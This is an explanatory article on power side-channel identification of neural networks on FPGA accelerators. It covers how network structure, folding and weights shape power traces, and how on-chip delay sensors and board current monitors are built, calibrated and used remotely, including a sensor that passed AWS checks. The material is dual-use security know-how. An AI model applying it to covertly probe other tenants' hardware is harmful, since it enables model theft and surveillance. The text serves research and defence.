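# Identifying neural networks on FPGA accelerators from their power draw

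## What does it mean to identify a neural network by its power draw?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip of logic blocks and wiring that engineers can configure into different circuits after manufacture. When a neural network runs on one, the chip's power draw rises and falls in a way that depends on the network. Identifying a network by its power draw means recording those changes and using them to work out which network is running. A network's owner can use this method to look for stolen copies, and an attacker can use it to find out which network someone else is running.

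Suppose a company has trained a network that spots defects in photographs of machine parts, and it suspects that a cloud service is selling predictions from a copy. As a customer, it can send the service photographs, but it cannot open the server or read the network off the chip. Comparing answers on ordinary photographs reveals little, because two good networks for the same task mostly agree, whoever trained them. Established methods for spotting a copied model examine its decision boundary, the inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another. These methods usually require access to the answers, and they work only for networks that sort things into classes. In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Meyers (2026) proposes identifying the network from its power draw, without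 using its answers. The company sends specially designed inputs, sensors on the chip record the supply voltage while the suspect network processes them, and the company compares the recordings with the power draw expected from its own network. An ordinary customer account does not provide these recordings, so the company also needs some access to the chip or help from whoever runs it.

Networks are worth identifying because copying one costs far less than making it. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models the size of GPT-3 and GPT-4. They also mention the suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models, though no definitive evidence has confirmed it. The networks in the FPGA experiments are far smaller and mostly classify images.

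### From network to circuit

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result *y* is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next, until the last layer produces the answer, such as one score for each type of object. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the answers fit a set of examples. Inference is running the trained network on new inputs, which is what the hardware described here does. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, distinguish a network's architecture (how many layers, how many neurons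 in each, which functions) from its parameters, the weights and biases. Two networks can have the same architecture but entirely different weights, and much of the confusion about identification comes from overlooking this.

Weights make up most of a network's size. A layer that connects each of *m* inputs to each of *n* neurons has *m* × *n* weights (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026, *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs*). One of the networks that Meyers tested recognizes handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels and has 64 neurons in each layer. Its first layer has 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights, which would fill about 200 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, need fewer weights because they reuse one small grid of them at every position in the image.

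Small chips have little room for weights, so designers quantise the network, which means storing weights and activations with fewer bits and accepting some loss of accuracy. A binary neural network uses only one bit per weight, which can be −1 or +1, so the 50,176 weights above fit into about 6 kilobytes. In Meyers's networks the activations are binary too, so a single XNOR gate can do each multiplication. If −1 is stored as the bit 0 and +1 as the bit 1, the product of two numbers is +1 exactly when their bits agree, and the gate then outputs 1. If *p* out of *n* pairs agree, the weighted sum is *p* − (*n* − *p*) = 2*p* − *n*, so the circuit only has to count ones. For example, weights of (+1, −1, −1, +1) and inputs of (+1, +1, −1, +1) agree in three places out of four, which gives 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, the same as the sum of the four products.

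An FPGA suits this kind of arithmetic well. According to Forcha and colleagues, it contains lookup tables, which are tiny memories that can implement any small piece of logic, along with arithmetic blocks, memory blocks, and programmable wiring between them. A configuration file called a bitstream sets all of it. Because of this flexibility, an FPGA needs about 14 times the dynamic power and 20 to 35 times the area of a custom-made chip for the same logic, according to figures cited in *Bottom-Up FPGA Reconfigurable Accelerator Overlay Generation* (Bouaziz, 2026). But a new design doesn't require manufacturing a new chip, and Meyers notes that FPGAs produce results quickly while using much less power than graphics processors.

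An accelerator is a circuit built to run neural networks quickly or with little energy. Many of the experiments on identification use accelerators made with FINN, an open-source framework that began at the FPGA maker Xilinx, now part of AMD. AMD still describes it as experimental. Meyers sets out the path from network to circuit in six steps:

1. The designer trains a quantised network with Brevitas, a companion software library.
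2. The designer exports it as a graph of operations.
3. FINN simplifies the graph.
4. FINN converts each operation into a matching hardware layer.
5. The designer, or FINN itself, decides how much of each layer should work in parallel.
6. Synthesis tools turn the result into a circuit for one particular FPGA.

FINN's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends whole-number formats of 1 to 8 bits, since wider ones use up more of the chip.

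The fifth step matters for identification. A layer of 64 neurons can get 64 hardware units, or 16 units that each handle four neurons in turn. This reuse of hardware is called folding, and it lets a large network fit on a small chip. The folded and unfolded versions compute the same function, but they are different circuits and take different amounts of time. A thief with a copy of the weights could choose a different folding from the owner's, so the owner's test should recognise the network whichever circuit implements it.

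### Accelerators for one network and accelerators for many

FINN produces dataflow accelerators, in which every layer of one particular network has its own hardware. Data stream from layer to layer, and all the layers work at the same time. In the binary version, the weights stay in lookup tables while one-bit activations flow past them. *Dataflow & Tiling Strategies in Edge-AI FPGA Accelerators* (2025) reports a speed of more than 10,000 small colour images per second on a modest FPGA. AMD's project page, *Dataflow compiler for QNN inference on FPGAs*, calls such a circuit "a physical representation of the implemented custom network in space". This is nearly literal, since *To Spike or Not to Spike?* (2023) describes such dedicated accelerators as having even the weights built into the hardware. However, changing the network usually means rebuilding the circuit, which Bouaziz stresses is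 slow.

A shared-engine accelerator has one fixed compute engine and runs each network as a program. The main example is AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU), a processor with its own instruction set that occupies part of the FPGA. A compiler translates each network into instructions for it. According to AMD's *Core Overview* (2024), one version of the DPU can run widely used image networks such as VGG, ResNet and YOLO. Switching between them requires no new bitstream. AMD's *DPU IP Details and System Integration* presents this as the important difference from dataflow designs, which it describes as "purpose-built for a single network".

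On a dataflow accelerator, a new network normally means a new circuit, so a power recording reflects the circuit's layout and timing as well as the weights. On a DPU the circuit never changes, so only the instruction sequence and the data passing through can distinguish two networks. The distinction is less sharp in FINN when a designer streams the weights from external memory, because one dataflow circuit can then serve several models or take new weights without a rebuild. Because of these differences, a method that works on one type of accelerator may fail on the other, and researchers have mostly tested each method on only one type.

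### Power as a side channel

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw, running time or electromagnetic emission, that lets an observer infer something about what a device is computing. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun made power analysis public in 1998 as a way to extract secret keys from cryptographic devices. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) describes its later use to uncover other secrets, including what a phone's user is doing and what is inside a neural network.

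Identification starts with a power trace, a sequence of readings over time that tracks the chip's power draw. The readings may measure voltage, current, or the delay of a signal inside the chip. A power fingerprint is the set of features in one or more traces that distinguishes one network from others. These features can be as coarse as the total draw over one inference or as fine as the pattern of draw from layer to layer.

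Power analysis traditionally required physical access to the device so that a probe could be attached to its supply line. A remote measurement uses circuits or sensors already on the chip or board, so the observer needs only software access or a share of the chip's logic. It works even between circuits with no data connection, because everything on the chip shares the same power delivery network of regulators, wiring and capacitors. The concern is greatest for a multi-tenant FPGA, whose area is divided among users who do not trust each other.

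Identifying a network requires much less information from a trace than extracting it does. Choosing one network from a list of 39 takes log₂ 39, or about 5.3 bits, while copying just the first layer of the binary digit reader takes 50,176 bits. A trace can therefore be far too noisy to reveal a single weight and still be good enough to identify the network.

### Three different questions

The words "identification" and "fingerprinting" cover at least three tasks in this literature, and success at one says little about the others.

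Identifying a neural network by its power draw can mean picking it from a list of known networks. *AmpereBleed*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, considers an outsider who controls an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the processor beside the FPGA. The program reads current sensors on the board while a DPU runs one of 39 image-recognition networks. Beforehand, the outsider has recorded labelled traces of all 39 and trained a classifier on them, a procedure known as profiling. The classifier then returns a name from the list. A plain classifier does this even when the network running is not on the list. The names in this experiment stand for architectures, so the result would not reveal which company's weights a given ResNet carries.

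An owner asks a yes-or-no question, whether the suspect service is running exactly its network. The owner knows everything about its own network, including every weight, but may know nothing about how the service built its accelerator. Knowing the network gives the owner an advantage over an outsider, because the owner can calculate in advance which inputs should make the network draw a lot of power and which should make it draw little. The test result has to depend on the weights and not on the chip, the temperature or the folding. Meyers therefore compared networks of identical architecture, which a fingerprint of structure alone could not have told apart.

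How exact the identification should be depends on the owner's purpose. Meyers wants the fingerprint to be sensitive to modifications such as retraining, compression or a change of number format. This suits an owner who is checking that a licensed network has not been tampered with. But it could be a weakness when an owner is looking for a stolen copy, because the thief might retrain the network slightly so that it no longer matches. A single threshold may not serve both purposes.

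A competitor might ask, "What is the structure of this unknown network?" without having a copy of the network, and perhaps without any candidates. In *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues attack a cloud FPGA to recover a network's layers and their settings from remote power measurements. The resulting description proves nothing about ownership, since thousands of parties may use the same published architecture.

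Attacks also differ in how much is unknown to the attacker. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) divide an attacker's possible targets into the hardware's design, the network's architecture, its parameters and the users' inputs. They note that most attacks on the last three assume the hardware's design is known. Their attack recovers part of that design, the folding and the number format, but it assumes that the attacker already knows the framework, the network and the possible configurations, and can place a sensor on the same chip, synchronized with the accelerator's clock.

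### Who is measuring whom

Four parties come up repeatedly. The owner trained the network or holds the rights to it. The hardware user runs a network on the FPGA, and may be the owner, a paying licensee or a thief. The outsider has no right to know what is running. The cloud provider controls the machine and decides who may load circuits and which sensors a customer's software may read.

In the case of the defect-spotting network, the cloud service is the hardware user, and it may rent its FPGAs from a separate provider. The owner, like a spy, then has to measure hardware that someone else operates, so any defence that stops spies may also stop the owner. The provider can solve this problem by giving the owner the sensor readings. Otherwise, the owner would need space on the same chip or a program on the same board. Space on the same chip is hard to get. Zhang and colleagues noted in *AmpereBleed*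 that commercial clouds had not yet begun to divide one FPGA among several customers.

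## Why do two networks on the same chip draw power differently?

A digital circuit represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. To change a bit from 0 to 1, the circuit has to charge the wire and the transistors attached to it, and the charge comes from the supply. Holding a bit steady costs almost nothing. Engineers call the power that goes into changing bits dynamic power. A chip also has static power, a leakage current that flows whether or not any bit changes, but *SHIELD* (2023), a paper on defending shared FPGAs, links the fluctuations that spies exploit to the dynamic part. The usual formula for dynamic power is

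$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

*V* is the supply voltage, and *f* is the clock frequency in cycles per second. *C* is the capacitance, the charge that the circuit's wires and transistors store per volt. The activity factor α is the share of that capacitance that switches from 0 to 1 in an average cycle. Only rising bits count, because a falling bit releases charge that the supply has already delivered. Some engineers count changes in both directions, and *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) notes that the formula then needs a factor of ½.

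While one circuit runs on one chip, *C*, *V* and *f* stay nearly constant, but α changes with the data. A wire that carries the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 in successive cycles changes value three times, but if the same bits arrive in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, it changes only once. Since reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the result, *'1'-bit Count-based Sorting Unit to Reduce Link Power in DNN Accelerators* (2026) proposes sorting the data before sending them to save power.

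Hardware measurements show the same dependence. *Characterization of a 28 nm smartpixels ASIC With On-Chip ML* (2025) describes a custom chip for particle detectors whose built-in neural network draws negligible dynamic power until its input changes. That network has no clock, but an FPGA accelerator's clock keeps switching, so the accelerator's draw never falls that low. *Efficient FPGA Implementation of Time-Domain Popcount for Low-Complexity Machine Learning* (2025) compares circuits that count ones, the main operation in a binary neural network. The ordinary counter, built from adders, drew significantly more dynamic power when the activity factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

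### From power to voltage

Most remote measurements pick up these changes as small dips in the supply voltage. The power delivery network has some resistance *R*, and some inductance *L*, which opposes sudden changes in current. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *MERCURY*, an attack on an accelerator running on an FPGA, model the dip as

$$V_{\text{drop}} = I \cdot R + L \cdot \frac{\Delta I}{\Delta t}$$

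where *I* is the current and Δ*I* is its change over a short time Δ*t*. The *I*·*R* part lasts as long as the current flows. The other part appears only while the current is changing, so it marks the moments when a burst of work begins or ends.

For example, a circuit with *C* = 50 nanofarads, *V* = 0.8 volts and *f* = 100 megahertz draws 0.32 watts at α = 0.1, which is a current of 0.4 amperes. If a new layer starts and α doubles to 0.2, the current rises to 0.8 amperes. With a resistance of 5 milliohms, the *I*·*R* drop goes from 2 to 4 millivolts. If the rise takes 2 nanoseconds and the inductance is 10 picohenries, the inductive drop adds 2 millivolts during the rise. The total drop reaches 6 millivolts and then settles at 4. In a real chip, capacitors in the power delivery network would smooth this out somewhat.

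Regulators hold the supply voltage within a narrow range, but that range is much wider than a dip of this size. In *AmpereBleed*, Zhang and colleagues report a range of 0.775 to 0.825 volts for one family of FPGAs. Their attack reads the current directly, which would vary with the workload even if the voltage were perfectly steady.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) points out that a sensor picks up the combined effect of everything on the chip. Two networks can produce different traces because they have different structures, because designers built their circuits differently, or because their weights and inputs cause different numbers of bits to change.

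### Structure

A network's structure determines which operations the chip performs, in what order, and how many of each. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay studied how this affects power draw on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source shared-engine accelerator. They put it on an FPGA board, connected an oscilloscope to the power supply and ran about 28 small networks with different settings. Convolutional layers produced evenly spaced peaks, while fully connected layers produced a finer, continuous pattern. Pooling layers, which average a few neighbouring values or pick the largest, produced a signal so weak that the researchers needed extra filters to see it clearly.

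The power draw also showed the size of a layer. Convolutional layers with 7 × 7 kernels (grids of weights) took longer than those with 3 × 3 kernels. This version of NVDLA can apply up to eight kernels at once, so a layer with 20 kernels ran in batches of 8, 8 and 4. Power rose with the number of kernels in use. An observer could therefore count the batches from the length of the phase and estimate the size of the last batch from its power draw.

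### One layer after another, or all at once

Phases are this easy to see on NVDLA because all the convolutional layers run one after another on a single convolution core. *FINN-R* (2018), a paper on a later version of the FINN framework, points out that single engines of this kind process layers in sequence. The phases still overlap somewhat, because NVDLA starts adding up partial results before a convolution has finished and loads the next layer's settings while the current one runs. Yan and colleagues therefore warn that its activity may not correspond strictly one-to-one with the network's layers.

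In a dataflow accelerator, each layer computes as soon as data reach it, according to *Benchmarking Quantized Neural Networks on FPGAs with FINN* (2021). When a three-layer network processes a steady stream of images, the last layer works on the first image while the middle layer works on the second and the first layer on the third. The sensor records only the sum of their activity, which repeats at the pace of the slowest layer. If a single image enters an idle accelerator, the layers start in order, although Meyers found that their activity still overlapped. An attacker who starts recording at an arbitrary moment may miss that start, as Lomet and colleagues point out.

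Designers of dataflow accelerators also tend to give larger layers more hardware, so that all layers take about the same number of clock cycles and fast layers don't have to wait for slow ones. *Scaling Binarized Neural Networks on Reconfigurable Logic* (2017) calls this rate balancing. A layer with four times the work usually takes longer on a shared engine, but in a balanced dataflow design it takes about the same time as the others and draws more power.

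### Implementation

One trained network can run on many different circuits, and the choice of circuit changes its trace considerably. The clearest case is folding. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons, each hardware unit computes one neuron per round, and each busy unit draws one unit of power:

| Hardware units | Rounds needed | Power during each round | Power × rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
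| 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 64 |

With 64 units, the layer appears as a short, tall spike. With 4 units, the spike becomes 16 times as long and one-sixteenth as high, although the network and its answers are the same. The total in the last column stays constant only in this simplified picture. In a real circuit, the longer run draws static power for more time, and a reused unit changes more bits as it switches from one neuron's weights to the next.

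Designers can also fold the inputs of each neuron. If every neuron has 64 inputs and its unit handles 16 at a time, each round takes four cycles. With 16 units, the layer of 64 neurons takes four rounds, or 16 cycles.

Meyers built a network with 64-neuron layers using 16, 8 or 4 units per layer. The complete designs, including the sensors, took up about 75%, 60% and 53% of the FPGA's logic slices. The folded networks gave longer and much weaker traces than an unfolded network, but the unfolded network had only 16 neurons per layer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of folding. The unfolded network and the 64-neuron version folded by four both had 16 units per layer, so the number of units alone cannot explain why the folded version's trace was so much weaker.

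Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, although they recorded electromagnetic emissions instead of power. They built one trained network in FINN four ways, storing data in either lookup tables or memory blocks and doing the arithmetic in either lookup tables or dedicated arithmetic blocks. A classifier trained on 1,000 traces from each version told the four apart with 100% accuracy, so anyone who assumed that a trace depends only on the network would have mistaken the four versions for different networks.

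Halving the clock frequency makes the same work take twice as long and draw half the dynamic power. Placement, meaning where on the chip the design tools put each part of the circuit, affects how strongly a given sensor registers that part. When Liu and colleagues folded their network heavily, the strongest emissions moved to a different spot on the back of the board.

### Weights and inputs

Two networks with the same structure, running on identical circuits, can change different numbers of bits. In the earlier example of a binary neuron, the weights and inputs agreed in three places out of four, so three of the four XNOR gates output a 1. If every weight had the opposite sign and the input stayed the same, only one gate would output a 1. If all the gates start at 0, the original neuron changes three gate outputs and the reversed one changes one.

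Larger number formats behave similarly. Fang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration*, simulated a grid of 64 × 64 multiply-and-add units and found that average power varied substantially with the weight's value. Power tended to rise with the number of bits that changed in the running total, and changes involving its higher-order bits used more power. The data also varied from layer to layer because some activation functions turn many values into zeros.

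Inputs also affect the trace. Liu and colleagues kept the network and circuit fixed and trained a classifier to identify, from the emissions alone, which of ten kinds of object was in the input image. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. In a separate comparison of folding levels, accuracy fell from 50% with light folding to 27% with heavy folding, so folding partly hides the effect of the data. The classifiers also depended on the circuit. When the researchers trained a classifier on one of their four circuit versions and tested it on another, accuracy mostly dropped to around 10%.

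### Which differences each kind of identification uses

On a DPU, every network runs on the same engine, so an outsider trying to identify which network from a list is running relies mainly on differences in network structure. The outsider's classifier can use any power difference that repeats from run to run, without separating its causes. On a dataflow accelerator, however, the classifier may learn features of one particular build, and it could then fail on the same network built with a different folding.

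A competitor trying to work out an unknown network's structure has to account for its implementation, because a phase that lasts twice as long may mean twice as many neurons or half as many hardware units. The height of the power signal distinguishes the two only if the competitor knows how much power one unit draws, so some attacks first recover the folding, the way neurons share hardware units.

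An owner looking for its own network has to rely on the weights and the inputs it sends, because an honest rival may use the same structure and a thief can change the implementation.

Networks that differ only in their weights are the hardest to tell apart because most of the differences cancel out in the total power. The first layer of Meyers's digit reader has 50,176 binary weights. If each weight independently had an even chance of agreeing with its input, the layer would produce 25,088 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 112. The totals for two unrelated networks would then typically differ by well under 1%, whereas folding the layer by four cuts its power in each round to a quarter. Trained weights aren't random, so the real difference may be larger, but the sensor also has to detect it through noise, temperature changes and other activity on the chip.

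Research on extracting weights also suggests that they have only a faint effect on power draw. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a simulated attacker sees the leakage from complete, trained networks without noise, yet still often needs an unexpectedly large number of traces to recover the exact weights. The owner of a network, however, already knows the weights and only has to check whether a trace fits them.

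That check depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Meyers's test uses a formula that estimates a binary network's power from its weights and input. In a preliminary experiment, he used the formula to select 128 ordinary images of digits, half with the highest predicted power and half with the lowest, and ran them on five networks with the same structure. The responses did not distinguish the network he had chosen the images for from the other four.

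## What equipment does a remote measurement need?

A remote observer who has a share of the FPGA's logic can build a voltage sensor from some of it. An observer who can only run a program on the processor beside the FPGA may be able to read the current monitors that manufacturers fit to many boards. Logic sensors take readings millions of times as often, but running a program on the board is much easier than loading a circuit next to someone else's.

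### How logic senses voltage

FPGA logic works with ones and zeros, so it can't directly measure a voltage such as 0.79 volts, but it can measure time. *SideLine* (2020), a study of how delay circuits in chips can leak secrets, reports that a signal takes longer to pass through a logic gate when the supply voltage is lower. A delay sensor uses this effect by sending a signal along a chain of stages and recording how many it passes in a fixed time.

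The most common delay sensor is the time-to-digital converter (TDC). It sends a clock edge, a clock signal's switch from 0 to 1, through a stretch of logic called the initial delay and then into a line of stages, each connected to a flip-flop (a one-bit memory). At a fixed moment, every flip-flop stores a 1 if the edge has reached its stage and a 0 if it hasn't. Designers usually build the line from the carry chain, the fast wiring that FPGAs use to carry digits in addition. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) gives the spacing between stages as 5 to 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), depending on the chip.

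Suppose a small TDC has eight stages of 20 picoseconds each, an initial delay of 1,920 picoseconds, and flip-flops that store their bits 2,000 picoseconds after the edge is launched. At normal voltage, the edge has 80 picoseconds left when it enters the line, enough for four stages, so the flip-flops hold 11110000. When the accelerator starts a layer, suppose the 0.8-volt supply drops by 1%, or 8 millivolts. Delay is roughly inversely proportional to voltage, so each delay grows by about 1%. The initial delay becomes about 1,939 picoseconds, which leaves time for only three stages, and the flip-flops hold 11100000. Counting the ones gives readings of 4 and 3. Taking one reading per clock cycle might give a trace such as 4, 4, 3, 3, 4.

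Most of the effect in this example comes from the initial delay. A 1% slowdown adds about 19 picoseconds to that delay, but less than a picosecond to the time the edge takes to pass through the four stages after it.

In real readings, the bits can be jumbled where the 1s give way to 0s, because a flip-flop can store either value if the signal changes just as it records. Drewes, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Turn on, Tune in, Listen up*, give examples from a line of 64 stages. One reading has 39 1s followed by 0s. The next has 36 1s, then the pattern 1001, then 0s. Going by the first 0, the edge travelled less far the second time, but going by the last 1, it travelled further. Drewes and colleagues therefore count all the 1s, which gives 39 and then 38. This count was also the most consistent along the line.

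### Ring oscillators and routing delay sensors

A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. Each inverter turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so with an odd number the signal flips on every pass around the loop and never settles. The loop runs faster at higher voltage, and a counter records how many cycles it completes in a fixed time.

A ring oscillator has to count cycles for long enough to reveal a small slowdown, which limits its sampling rate. A loop that runs at 500 megahertz completes only five cycles in 10 nanoseconds, too few to reveal a 1% slowdown. Over 200 nanoseconds it completes 100 cycles, and the same slowdown changes the count by one, but this allows at most 5 million readings per second. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021), which proposes ring oscillators as a defence against attacks on chips, notes the same limit. Moini and colleagues rejected ring oscillators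 for their own attack because they needed to follow changes from one clock cycle to the next. Ring oscillators can still work against slower targets. In *AmpereBleed*, Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that sampled them at 2 megahertz to spy on an encryption circuit running at 20 megahertz.

Spielmann, Glamočanin and Stojilović (2023), in *RDS*, replaced the TDC's carry chain with the ordinary wires and switches that connect an FPGA's logic. In their routing delay sensor, one clock edge travels to 128 flip-flops by separate routes. Many of the routes take almost the same time, so a slight slowdown can make many flip-flops miss the edge at once. A slowdown that changes a TDC's output from 11110000 to 11100000 might change a routing delay sensor's from 11111110 to 11010010, which has three fewer ones instead of one fewer. Attacks on an AES encryption circuit needed on average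 35% fewer traces to recover the key with the routing delay sensor than with a TDC.

| | TDC | Ring oscillator | Routing delay sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can take a reading every clock cycle | Needs many cycles per reading | Can take a reading every clock cycle |
| Sensitivity | High | Low, suited to slow changes | High, often better than a TDC |
| Placement | Stages must follow one vertical column of the chip | Easy to place | Design tools can place it freely |
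| Detection | Long carry chain and unusual timing give it away | Closed loop makes it the easiest to find | No carry chain needed for sensing, but timing is still unusual |

These ratings mostly follow Spielmann and colleagues, who were promoting their own new sensor but tested it against a standard TDC on several boards. They also describe ring oscillators as small, which is true of a single one. However, Udugama, Jayasinghe and Parameswaran (2024), in *Sensors for Remote Power Attacks*, cite a setup that needed 64 of them and took up 128 slices, the units in which FPGA makers group logic. In their comparison, the TDC took up 34 slices and the routing delay sensor took up 40.

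Cloud providers can find closed loops fairly easily, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) bans them. The ban rules out ordinary ring oscillators, but the TDC that Drewes and colleagues built passed all of Amazon's design checks, and they loaded it onto rented Amazon FPGAs. Scanning for sensors is difficult because many kinds of logic can act as one. Researchers have built sensors from multiplexers, and Zhang, Zou and colleagues, in *LeakyDSP*, built one from the blocks that FPGAs provide for arithmetic. Under the same added load, this sensor's reading changed about three times as much as that of a TDC in the same place. Udugama and colleagues argue that any logic affected by voltage fluctuations could become a sensor.

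### Calibration

A TDC works only if the edge is inside the line when the flip-flops store their bits. If the initial delay is too long, the sensor reads 00000000, and a further drop in voltage doesn't change the reading. If it is too short, the sensor reads 11111111, and small drops don't change the reading either. Temperature and small manufacturing differences change the delay, so a setting that works on one chip can make the same design useless on another.

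Calibration means adjusting the initial delay until the sensor responds well. For a TDC with 128 flip-flops, the target is a reading of about 64, which leaves room for voltage changes in both directions. A routing delay sensor has no ordered line, and therefore no middle reading to aim for, so its operator looks for a setting at which a voltage drop flips as many bits as possible. Its sensitivity comes with a narrower working range, so a temperature change can push it out of calibration more easily.

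Calibration also makes the absolute level of a trace arbitrary. Two sensors can give average readings of 30 and 110 for the same voltage because their operators chose different initial delays. To compare networks across chips, an analyst therefore has to use the changes within each trace or first put the traces on a common scale.

Drewes and colleagues measured how much calibration matters. While running, their tunable TDC can adjust both how long the edge travels before the flip-flops record it and when in the target's clock cycle they do so. The second adjustment helps because a circuit draws most of its current just after each clock tick. A sensor that takes one reading per cycle, always when little current flows, would miss most of the activity.

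To find the best moment, they recorded the chip with the target off, then with it on, and subtracted one recording from the other. On the Amazon FPGA, the recording without a target showed a steady 250-megahertz signal, which they attributed to Amazon's own control logic. A sensor tuned to the strongest signal could have measured this signal instead of the target's.

They then trained a classifier on four boards to tell apart 13 applications and tested it on a fifth board. The applications included ten encryption designs, an arithmetic circuit and an otherwise empty chip, but no neural networks. With both adjustments at their worst settings, the classifier was right 32% of the time, against about 8% for random guessing. Adjusting the travel time raised this to 51%, adjusting the moment of the reading as well raised it to about 75%, and using edges of the opposite direction raised it to 81%.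 The starting settings were deliberately bad, so an untuned sensor would usually do better than 32%. Still, poor tuning may be the reason an experiment fails to identify a network, even if the power draw contains enough information.

### Where the sensor is and when it records

A voltage drop is larger in some parts of the chip than in others. Zhang and colleagues tested this for *LeakyDSP* by filling two regions of a small FPGA with 8,000 power-wasting circuits, then placing their sensor and a TDC in each of six regions in turn. Their sensor responded most strongly inside one of the two busy regions and more weakly in the two regions farthest away, though it still detected the load there. An outsider who rents part of a chip cannot choose how close the sensor is to the target, and an owner who needs the hardware user's cooperation may not be able to either.

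Using several sensors makes a measurement depend less on the position of any one. Meyers spread five TDCs across the chip in his experiments on folding. A classifier estimating the number of neurons in a layer reached 82% accuracy with the best single sensor and 85% with all five. The gain is small, perhaps because the sensors mostly registered the same voltage changes. He also used five sensors for the owner's test and averaged their readings.

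Averaging repeated runs probably helps more. If the noise is random and independent from run to run, averaging *n* runs divides it by √*n*, so 20 runs reduce it by a factor of about 4.5 and 100 runs by a factor of 10. Meyers's ownership test consists of 256 inferences, and he repeated each measurement 20 times, for a total of 5,120 inferences.

The choice of runs to average also matters. Averaging runs of the same input preserves its effect on the power draw, which the owner's test needs. In his first measurements of folding, Meyers averaged 100 runs with different images, which reduces the effect of any single image and leaves what the runs have in common, mainly the network and its circuit. An owner can resend an input as often as the service allows, but an outsider who wants to study one input has to wait for the victim to repeat it. Moini and colleagues assumed that the victim would,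 as might happen with video from a surveillance camera.

The traces also have to line up before they can be averaged. At 100 megahertz, readings are 10 nanoseconds apart. If a peak lasts two readings and the traces' starting points differ by three, averaging will smear the peak. An owner who sends the inputs over the internet knows when they left, but network delays can vary by milliseconds, which is hundreds of thousands of readings.

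The start of an inference can be visible in the trace itself. Meyers saw a clear voltage drop at that point. His experiments on folding, however, used extra wires from the accelerator that an outsider would not have. These wires signaled when data passed from layer to layer, and the sensor logic used the signals to start and stop recording. He reports that an existing method could recover the layer boundaries from the traces alone, with occasional small errors. Spielmann and colleagues also triggered their recordings with the signal that started each encryption, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would have to align the traces some other way.

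Storing the readings can be a problem too. A TDC with 128 flip-flops running at 100 megahertz produces 1.6 gigabytes of raw data per second. Counting the 1 bits on the chip reduces each reading to one byte, but that is still 100 megabytes per second. Experimenters therefore record short windows into memory on the FPGA and copy them out afterwards. The traces that Meyers shows for folded networks contain up to about 500 readings, which cover 2.5 microseconds at 200 megahertz.

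### Current monitors already on the board

Newer FPGAs contain a built-in monitor for voltage and temperature, but it is too slow to replace a delay sensor. According to *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020), the version in one family of large AMD chips samples at 0.2 megahertz, or once every 5 microseconds. One of Meyers's traces could therefore begin and end between two readings.

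Many boards also carry separate chips that measure current. A common one is the INA226 from Texas Instruments. It measures the voltage across a shunt resistor, a low-value resistor in the supply line, and the current follows from Ohm's law. For example, a current of 1 ampere through 2 milliohms produces 2 millivolts.

For *AmpereBleed*, Zhang and colleagues looked at eight boards that combine an FPGA with an Arm processor and found 14 to 22 of these monitors on each. On the ZCU102 board, one monitor covers the FPGA's logic, and others cover the processor cores and the memory. The Linux system on that board shows the readings as files that any program can open. The observer needs no circuit on the FPGA and no calibration.

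The monitor's readings of current are much more useful than its readings of voltage. It reports current in steps of 1 milliampere, voltage in steps of 1.25 millivolts, and power in steps of 25 milliwatts. Zhang and colleagues filled the FPGA with 160,000 power-wasting circuits and switched them on in groups of 1,000. Each group raised the current reading by about 40 steps and the power reading by one or two. Switching on all 160 groups changed the voltage reading by only about one step.

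In one experiment, the current reading varied 261 times as much as the count from a set of ring oscillators. This ratio compares the steps of two different instruments under a steady load, with 10,000 readings averaged at each level. It shows that the current monitor is good at measuring sustained activity, but not that it can follow rapid changes.

By default, the INA226 on these boards updates its reading only every 35 milliseconds. An administrator can shorten the interval to 2 milliseconds, but an ordinary program cannot. Reading the file more often than the sensor updates returns the same value again. In a separate experiment on an encryption circuit, Zhang and colleagues read the current 1,000 times per second and collected 100,000 samples. At the default interval, only about 2,860 of them could have been new readings.

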